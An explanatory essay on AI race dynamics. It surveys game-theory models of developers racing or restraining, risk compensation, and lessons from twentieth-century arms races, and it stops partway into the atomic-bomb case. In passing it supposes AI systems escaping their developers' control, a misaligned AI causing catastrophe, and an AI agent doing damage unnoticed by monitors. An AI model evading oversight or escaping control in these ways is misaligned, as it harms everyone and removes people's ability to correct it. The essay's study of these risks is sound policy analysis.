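# Can efforts to stop an AI race make the race worse?

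## What does it mean to make a race worse by fighting it?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states develop artificial intelligence faster than they would without competitors. A company that expects a competitor to release a stronger model soon has a reason to cut its own testing short, and a government that expects a foreign army to have better AI has a reason to press its own laboratories for speed. This pressure is called the race dynamic. It worries people mainly because several developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most or all intellectual work, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A mistake made in haste with such a system could harm everyone, including people in countries that never joined the race.

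People who fear this outcome have founded companies that promised more care, tried to secure a lead for their own country, lobbied to keep advanced chips from rivals, warned governments, researched safety and held products back. All of these are "safety efforts", which here means anything done to reduce the danger from AI or from the race to build it. Critics say some of these efforts gave a competitor something it lacked or gave everyone a new reason to hurry.

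### Why developers race when both would rather not

Two developers, Alder and Birch, must each choose between restraint (longer testing, later release) and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome after accounting for the risks, with Alder's number first.

| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
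| Alder races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Birch restrains, Alder gets 4 points by restraining and 5 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better for Alder in both cases, and Birch faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each instead of 4. This is a coordination trap, in which sensible choices made without malice lead to a result that everyone likes less than one they could have reached together. Game theorists call this version the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Exchanging promises to restrain does not solve it, because if Alder trusts Birch's promise, Alder gains a point by breaking its own.

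Suppose the value of racing alone falls from 5 to 3, perhaps because both developers have come to think that a rushed system might escape its developer's control.

| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Alder now does best by doing whatever Birch does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose Alder thinks Birch will restrain with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p to Alder and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two thirds. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better at every value of p.

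This is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, describes it as a tension between risk and mutual benefit that raises a question of trust. If racing alone is worth 5, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty. If it is worth 3, each side mainly needs good evidence about the other, and a conditional commitment (a promise to hold back only if named others verifiably do too) may be enough.

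In this example, a well-meant act could also do damage. If it lowers Alder's confidence in Birch from 70% to 60%, Alder switches from restraint to racing, even though the payoffs haven't changed. If it makes a solo victory look more valuable, raising its payoff from 3 back above 4, trust is no longer enough to prevent racing.

### Which version fits AI?

Writers on AI disagree about this. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma unless someone intervenes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-round dilemma between the United States and China. In this model, cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

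The condition that separates the two versions is clearest in a model from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Reaching AGI first is worth A, and coming second is worth B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk.

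When both keep the baseline pace, each expects (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from breaking ranks:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the gain from breaking ranks, minus the cost of risk c, is positive, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, they face a stag hunt. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, for example, the gain before subtracting c is 2, so the game becomes a stag hunt once both countries judge c to be greater than 2. Racing is still the best reply to racing, however large c is, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears c whether or not it races too.

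*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race is a stag hunt. In its model, the winner gains W if it keeps control of its AI, everyone loses D if it does not, and nobody gains or loses if nobody builds. Building alone is then a bad bet whenever the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if the loss is as large as the prize, 10% if it is nine times as large, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as large. The essay notes that several heads of AI companies have publicly given probabilities of 10% or more, or have declined to call the risk negligible. It concludes that, on their own stated views, an agreement is feasible in the game-theoretic sense, with verification and assurance being the hard part.

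A commenter under the essay pointed out a weakness, which is that a leader may put W very high if they think getting superintelligence soon could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 argument the essay quotes, raises a related difficulty. He thinks governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake. In the RAND model, the reward A and the cost c would then rise together, and the result could be positive or negative. Abraham and colleagues list this link between reward and cost among the things their model leaves out.

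These works show that which of the two tables applies depends on what the competitors believe about the prize and the danger, though none of them measures either. Warnings, research findings and public commitments change those beliefs.

### Moloch, and the case that he is losing

The nickname "Moloch" for coordination traps comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), published on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and used it to personify whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. He writes that treating the system as if it had a will makes it clearer that it has none.

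One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches his off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they begin to copy him. Once four hundred filters are off, Steve earns only $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still filter earn $300. The farmers then draw up a pact to run filters, but one stays out, and others again begin switching theirs off. Alexander concludes that a self-interested farmer may want a pact to exist but want even more to be the one who doesn't sign it.

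Alexander sees the same pattern in many places. Competitors discover that they can win by sacrificing something they value, and those who refuse fall behind. Once all have made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead and everyone has lost what they gave up. Arms races are one of his examples. He observes that large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence, even though in peacetime this only takes money from other uses, because a country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbour that spent more.

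Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), answers by comparing the examples with what actually happens. Most countries keep military spending to a moderate share of their economies, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Local governments pass rules that businesses dislike. People who meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma often cooperate. Hardly anything in life, he argues, is close to perfect competition, in which many sellers offer identical goods, anyone can enter the market, and competitors must sacrifice whatever they can for an advantage. He thinks those who despair reason as though every market were like this. He concedes that this record of restraint and cooperation would not protect anyone against an AGI.

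The blog Nintil makes a similar case at greater length and also relies on repeated encounters. AI fits this argument awkwardly, because the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation only while future encounters are likely. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, the two countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI, and then play stops. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if both countries do better in the meantime by developing steadily than by sprinting. It becomes harder to sustain as AGI comes to look imminent.

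Mowshowitz's correction still matters. If the trap already held every developer completely, all of them would be racing as hard as they could, and no safety effort could make the race dynamic any stronger. The looser the trap is, the more restraint developers still have to lose. So an optimist about Moloch has more reason to worry about clumsy interventions, at least in this respect.

In closing passages that Nintil reproduces, Alexander puts his hope in a superintelligence that cares about human values and can end the competition permanently. A reader who is persuaded has a motive to help build one before someone careless does.

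### Two opponents and six routes

The opponent in "arming your opponent" can be a particular rival, such as a careless company or a hostile state, or it can be the race itself. Restricting chip sales might slow a foreign laboratory but intensify the race by convincing its government to spend heavily on it. A company that gave a competitor its best monitoring tools would strengthen that competitor, but might make the race less intense if both could then prove that they were testing properly. A rival's gain is therefore not by itself evidence of harm. The effect also depends on how careful the rival is and how others respond when they see it catching up.

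A safety effort can strengthen one or both of these opponents in six ways. The examples illustrate the mechanism and are not claims about any actual company or state.

- Entry adds one more competitor to the race. Researchers who distrust the existing companies found a careful one, and the existing companies speed up to stay ahead of it.
- Supply produces knowledge, tools or talent that speed up AI development. A technique for making a model follow instructions safely also makes it a better product, and every developer adopts it.
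- Provocation makes a rival respond to a protective move by competing harder. One state cuts off another's supply of chips, and the second responds with a crash programme to make its own; between states this resembles a security dilemma, in which each side's protection makes the other less secure.
- Justification turns arguments made for safety into arguments for racing. A minister hears that superintelligence could be catastrophic in the wrong hands and decides that his country must have it first.
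- Risk compensation leads developers to respond to safer technology by taking more risk, which cancels some or all of the gain. Better monitoring halves the chance that an AI agent does damage unnoticed, and its developer then gives the agent twice as much access.
- Displacement passes customers, talent or the lead from a party that holds back to a less careful one. A company delays a model for six months of tests, and its customers sign contracts with a competitor that did not.

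Supply and displacement can help a single rival directly. Provocation and justification mostly affect the race dynamic by changing how urgent the contest looks. Entry can also affect that dynamic, by making it less likely that everyone will hold back. Risk compensation can happen even when a developer has no rivals. Several of these mechanisms may operate at once. For example, a new company might enter the race, train engineers who later leave for its competitors, and defend its existence with warnings that investors take as a reason to invest.

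### What counts as a backfire

An effort to stop a race backfires if it leaves the danger higher than it would have been without the effort. An effort that achieves nothing has not backfired, nor has one that did some harm but more good. In risk compensation, a developer responds to a safety gain by taking more risk, and the effort backfires only if that extra risk exceeds the gain. If the extra risk cancels nine tenths of the gain, a tenth remains, and even full cancellation only returns the danger to where it was.

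A campaign against an AI race makes the race worse if it leaves the risk higher than it would have been without the campaign. A rise in risk since the campaign began isn't enough to show this. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10% when a campaign began and 14% five years later. If the chance would have reached 18% without the campaign, the campaign helped a great deal. If it would have reached 12%, the campaign backfired. If it would have reached 14% anyway, the campaign had no effect on the risk.

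Nobody can observe how a race would have gone without the efforts to stop it, and it is hard to estimate. People start safety efforts when they see a race speeding up, so efforts and acceleration will tend to appear together even if the efforts slow the race down. It is also hard to know what others would have done instead. If the careful founders had not started their company, someone else might have started a similar one a year later, in which case their decision added a year of extra competition and whatever resulted from it.

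The danger of a race also can't be measured directly. Analysts can count model releases, spending or weeks of testing, but a faster race is not always more dangerous, and a catastrophe that has not happened provides no rates to compare. It is also hard to establish why a company or government sped up, because the people who know most about the decision often have an interest in blaming a competitor.

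Three things can partly substitute for the missing comparison. A formal model can show the conditions under which a route does harm. Historians can examine the outcomes of older arms races. Dated records can also reduce the guesswork, such as a rival's budget before and after a restriction, or a memo written at the time explaining why a release was brought forward.

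## What do formal models say about more competitors and cheaper safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which bears directly on the effect of new competitors entering. It models how much safety rival teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. The paper began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In the model, a race between n teams runs as follows.

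1. Each team draws a capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

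Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ determines how much a team can gain by being reckless. If µ is 0.5, a weak team that takes no precautions beats any fully careful rival. If µ is 5, the gap between two teams is usually too wide for skipping precautions to close.

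### Adding a team

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In this case, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

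s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by making their own AI more dangerous, while cutting a corner helps them as much as before.

All the teams in this model have the same motives, so the result applies when one more ordinary competitor joins the race. It doesn't cover a founder who would rather lose than cut safety.

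### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability, x, but not the other teams'. Each team chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a limit of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Less capable teams therefore take more risks.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough to discourage the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and wins with safety s, the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the teams' enmity. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be less than s − Δ. It has no incentive to do so as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which means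 a 60% chance of disaster.

The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger, but the effect reverses when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging groups to merge. Splitting up existing teams would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to stay ignorant of each other's capabilities.

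In the table, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when µ is 1 and more dangerous when µ is 5. Lower enmity reduces the danger throughout, and the paper suggests lowering it by building trust and sharing discoveries. The paper acknowledges that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of trust.

These results depend largely on two assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, and only the winner's safety affects the outcome. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed the first assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory, and they found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning about rivals then leads states to compete less if they discover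 a wide gap between them, but to cut corners if they discover they are close.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), the same researchers showed that the model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. If luck plays a larger part, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because most competitors can see that cutting corners would gain them little. The draft also drops the second assumption and lets the losers' carelessness contribute to a disaster. The more it contributes relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be the weaker competitors, who cut more corners, and because each competitor is tempted to rely on the others to be careful.

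A safety effort that publishes how capable every developer's systems are could therefore make a race less intense when there is a clear leader and more intense when the developers are nearly equal.

### When cheaper safety lowers the risk

Safety research makes it easier to be careful, but it can backfire through risk compensation if developers respond by speeding up too much. In a hypothetical example, suppose a developer's chance of causing a disaster is 2% for each unit of speed, so the risk at speed 5 is 10%. Researchers then halve the danger to 1% per unit. The risk falls to 5% if the developer stays at speed 5, but it exceeds the original 10% if the developer goes faster than speed 10.

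- If the developer stays at speed 5, the risk falls to 5%.
- If it goes up to speed 7, the risk is 7%, and the extra speed has cancelled two of the five points gained.
- If it doubles its speed to 10, the risk is back at 10%. This is the break-even point.
- If it goes up to speed 12, the risk is 12%, and the research has backfired.

When safety improves, a developer acting in its own interest can speed up until the risk is as high as before. Suppose its reward is its speed v multiplied by its chance of avoiding a disaster, which is v(1 − dv) if d is the danger per unit of speed. The reward is largest at v = 1/(2d), where the risk dv is one half, whatever d is. Halving d therefore doubles the speed the developer chooses and leaves the risk unchanged. No real company has so simple a reward, so the example shows only that full compensation is possible.

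Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors have developed a fuller version, the safety-performance trade-off (SPT) model. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, explains the model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the model, each developer chooses how much performance to aim for, knowing that higher performance brings more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but competitors respond by aiming higher, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

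The result changes if the developers are already at what the group calls the performance boundary, where any further performance is prohibitively costly. They cannot convert safety into speed there, so every safety gain lowers the risk. In the numerical example, a chip shortage that limited the developer to speed 8 would limit the risk to 8%. Safety research may therefore do the most good among careless developers, because they are likely to be at the boundary. For developers who are already fairly careful, a small safety improvement may encourage recklessness, and only a large one is sure to help.

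Modeling Cooperation thinks safety improvements are very unlikely to raise total risk in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Normally, the group writes, risk compensation removes part of the benefit, as it may with seat belts and bicycle helmets. It adds that AI is a harder case because companies accept more risk to beat their rivals.

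Total risk rises more easily in a second model from the same circle of researchers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing over a dangerous technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a limited version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Its knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, and a state that reaches full mastery can deploy without any risk of disaster. A state scores 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is again the enmity, and both sides score −1 if there is a disaster.

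In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and the limited version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version carries a risk above roughly 20%, neither state uses it before mastering the technology. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it if they are level with each other. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. A research programme that cut the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy a version they had avoided, and the total risk would rise. Any further cut would reduce the total risk, because both states would already be using the powerful version at every stage.

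Higher enmity between rivals never lowers the total risk and often raises it. But it also makes a given safety improvement more likely to help, because bitter rivals deploy the powerful version even when it is very dangerous.

In their draft, Stafford and colleagues apply the argument to autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from fully autonomous robots for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake, and a partial improvement in safety could persuade them that the weapons are safe enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until the results together would greatly reduce the risk, or work on the safety of a weaker version that states might use instead. Waiting has a downside if a rival is about to deploy the powerful version anyway.

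There is little evidence of risk compensation in AI itself. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers reinforcement learning from human feedback as an arguable case. This method trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which makes AI more reliable. The essay suggests that this may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, though nobody knows which models they would have released without it.

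### Leads, ties and desperate laggards

Stafford and colleagues also ask whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. They compare the competitors to runners near the finish. A runner far behind gives up, and two level runners can each hope to win honestly, but a runner slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only chance of winning.

In one model, a lagging state gambles if enmity is high and its less advanced technology still works reasonably well. If such a state catches up, it can achieve the same performance at lower risk, so the race becomes safer. If enmity is only moderate, or the lagging state has little hope, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. With three competitors, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader.

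Securing a lead for the more careful side could make a race safer if the lead is large enough to make the rival give up, but a smaller lead might produce the most dangerous state of the race. Stafford and colleagues are reluctant to advise outsiders to help either side, and think that reducing enmity may be better.

### Penalties and rewards

The competitors in all these models calculate their best move. In evolutionary models, they instead copy whoever is doing well, so successful habits spread. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extends such a model by The Anh Han and co-authors. Some developers always take precautions, and others never do. Those who never do move s times as fast (s now stands for speed) and spend nothing on safety, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything they have gained.

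If the prize is close, it matters far more than any income along the way. Suppose careless development is s times as fast as careful development but has a probability p of losing the prize. Two careless competitors then have an expected prize per round s(1 − p) times that of two careful ones, so both are better off if both are careful when p is above 1 − 1/s. But careful development spreads by itself only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careful developer who competes with a careless one loses the whole prize. If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, carelessness spreads even though all developers would be better off if everyone took precautions.

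A penalty or a reward can help here. Under the same condition, if p is 50%, a penalty would have to take more than 56% of a careless winner's prize before caution spread by itself. A reward could have the same effect if it made a careful winner's prize more than 2.25 times as large. Rivals could also discipline one another without a regulator. Abraham and colleagues, whose two-country model appeared above, mention 2021 work by Han and others on how rewards, punishments and sanctions between competitors can promote cooperation.

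If the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more. When the risk is also low, developers may instead be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and penalties would then hold back useful innovation. A rule that suits the last stage of the race could therefore do harm if a government imposed it decades too early.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also took into account that some firms have far more connections than others. In simulations of these uneven networks, careless development became much less common and less regulation was needed. A regulator might then influence every firm through a few well-connected ones. Arranging the developers in a regular grid, where each had the same number of neighbours, had almost no effect.

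These limits are a poor guide to superintelligence. In the model, careless developers lose their winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If careful developers and bystanders also lost everything, precautions would be worth taking at much lower risk.

### Which game is the AI race?

The models from Abraham and colleagues and from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can each produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest for superintelligence a trust dilemma, because the assumption that makes racing attractive, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also implies that the race is extremely dangerous.

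The most detailed case for restraint is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from May that has not been peer reviewed. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the paper's model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

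The key quantity is C, the cost of a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe victory. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas in the appendix give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. This is a stag hunt.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

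Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less tempting when neither side is sure of winning. In an uneven race, the leader may also pause while the laggard races. If the leader would have a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, this happens for values of C between roughly 1.0 and 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion, and it is a form of displacement.

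The three models differ in ways that their conclusions depend on.

| | If both sides hold back | Source of the danger | Best reply to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One country still reaches AGI, without the added risk | Any country that accelerates; a second one adds nothing | Always race |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Nobody builds and nothing changes | The winner's AI | Race, unless loss of control is certain |
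| Roussel and colleagues | One state still wins, safely | The winner's AI, if the winner raced | Race if C is low, pause if it is high |

All three models have only two sides. In the two-country model of Abraham and colleagues, AGI is certain to arrive, and both countries agree on how large the prize and the danger are. The forum essay gives the two sides equal chances and treats defeat as being as bad as victory is good, though according to the essay, neither choice moves the boundary between the two games. Roussel and colleagues let the sides differ in strength but assume that the race ends as soon as one of them wins.

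Roussel and colleagues describe holding back as a pause, but in their equations a state that pauses can still win, so a mutual moratorium is a slower, safer race that someone still wins. The paper therefore gives weaker support for a lasting ban than its title suggests. Only the forum essay models an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, and it assumes that this outcome would last.

The results also depend on whether a second racer increases the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that it does not, but acknowledge that their game would change if the risk grew with the number of racers. The forum essay's author writes in reply to a comment that if a misaligned AI built by the losing side could also cause a catastrophe, each side might prefer to hold back even when the other did not.

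Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes between 2023 and 2025 as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. They infer that a moratorium may be closer than commonly assumed, if nothing else changes. But C is a ratio, so a warning that doubled both the loss leaders feared and the value they placed on winning would leave C unchanged.

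None of these researchers has tested a model against how states or companies behaved in an actual race. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, but the model depends on what governments believe. The forum essay relies on public remarks by the heads of AI companies, whose actions may not match their words. Nobody has measured what American or Chinese leaders would sacrifice to win, how much danger they see, or how likely they think the other side is to reciprocate restraint. Older arms races offer a partial check, because archives that opened later show what each side believed about the other when it decided to build.

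## What do past arms races show about moves meant to end them?

In past arms races, governments and scientists often made moves meant to keep themselves safe or to end the race. Theories of arms races suggest when such moves provoke a rival, and four twentieth-century cases show how rivals responded.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. The dilemma arises because no world government protects all states. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950, and Jervis (1978) worked out when it is severe and when it hardly matters in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

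States can rarely protect themselves without threatening others, as a householder can by putting bars on the windows. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis thinks the British were half right, since Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but that they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to the British navy.

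The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, and whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis combines these two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms for attack and defence look alike | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | Arming alarms others, but it protects its owner more than it threatens them. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
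| They look different | A state can show that it is peaceful, and preparations for an attack give warning, but aggression may still succeed. | States can be safe without threatening anyone. |

The second condition also affects whether arming leads to more arming. Suppose a state spends $100 million on forces that could attack its neighbour. If defence is cheaper than attack, the neighbour might cancel the threat with $50 million, the first state might respond with $25 million, and spending shrinks each round. If the neighbour needs $150 million, the first state might respond with $225 million, and spending grows each round.

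A mistaken belief that moving first brings an advantage can do as much damage as a real advantage. Before 1914, most decision-makers expected a short war that would favour whoever moved first, because Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive. They armed and planned accordingly. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defenders an overwhelming advantage.

Jervis adds that a state can risk trusting others if a broken promise would not ruin it. Both sides in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb wanted to be safe. Opponents thought their country was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

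Rivals have sometimes changed these conditions by agreement. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its home waters but would have had trouble attacking the other's. The agreement lasted until Japan abandoned it in the mid-1930s.

### Provoked or tempted?

According to the spiral view, a state that arms frightens its rival into arming too, even if neither wants to fight. According to the deterrence view, the rival is looking for a weakness to exploit, and a state that holds back gives it one. The two views lead to opposite policies, so a government that misjudges its rival can make matters worse either by arming or by holding back.

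A rival's behaviour alone seldom settles whether the spiral view or the deterrence view is right. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, so states in a security dilemma may not recognise it. He therefore looks to the archives. If the spiral view is right, private records should show leaders who feared attack, thought of their own weapons as defensive and would have welcomed measures to stabilise the situation, but held back from compromise mainly because they feared being exploited. If the deterrence view is right, the records should show leaders who wanted to expand and took concessions as an invitation to do so.

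Soviet records and testimony contain evidence of both offensive and defensive motives. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist, which fits the deterrence view. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 is harder to classify. Jervis reads recent scholarship as indicating that Khrushchev wanted them partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he probably cared about Berlin because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany, which looks defensive.

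Some rivals fit neither view. A government may want only safety but feel safe only with a larger army than its neighbour's. If the neighbour feels the same, reassurance cannot satisfy both. Jervis calls the most persistent form of this problem a "deep" security dilemma.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also made major contributions to the mathematics of weather, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. For two countries with arms levels x and y, they are

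dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arms grow. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and m and n measure how strongly expense and weariness restrain it. The grievances g and h drive each country to arm regardless of what the other does.

Arms stop changing when both speeds are zero, which happens at

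x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and y = (mh + bg)/(mn − ab)

The countries settle at these levels if mn is greater than ab, so that the brakes outweigh the reactions. If a and b are 0.5 and the other four numbers are 1, both countries settle at 2. If only the first country's grievance, g, rises from 1 to 2, the first country settles at about 3.33 and the second at about 2.67.

The second country now has a third more arms, although its own motives have not changed. An observer in the first country who saw only the rival's budget might conclude that the rival had become more hostile. Richardson suspected this mistake was common. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes his opinion that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness". Conversely, if g falls from 1 to 0, the first country settles at 0.67 and the second at 1.33, so a change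 in one country's motives reduces both countries' arms.

If ab is greater than mn, small moves can have large effects. Suppose a and b are 1.5, m and n are 1, and both grievances are −1, which means that each country is content and would rather disarm. Both will disarm if their combined arms level is below 4, but if it is above 4, both will keep arming despite being content. Two countries at 1.9 each would therefore disarm, but if one of them added 0.4 out of alarm, the total would reach 4.2 and a race would begin.

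A third country can also upset a stable pair because, as Smith notes, three countries may be unstable together even when every pair among them is stable. Suppose each country reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6 and has a brake of 1. Any two of them settle down, but with three, each country's combined reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, which exceeds the brake, and arms keep growing. In this version of the entry route, the newcomer doesn't have to be reckless.

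The evidence for the equations is thin. Richardson tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points lay almost exactly on a line, but there were only four. Smith explains that pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry that wants orders, could produce the same growth without either side reacting to the other. Later statistical work has found few stable relationships of the kind Richardson proposed. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997.

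Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. In the following four cases people did, and judging the effect of their moves requires asking what the rival would have done anyway.

### The atomic bomb and the rival that never built one

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard left Germany in 1933, when Hitler came to power, and realised later that year that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He urged physicists in other countries to keep their results secret. In the summer of 1939, he helped draft a letter warning President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it.

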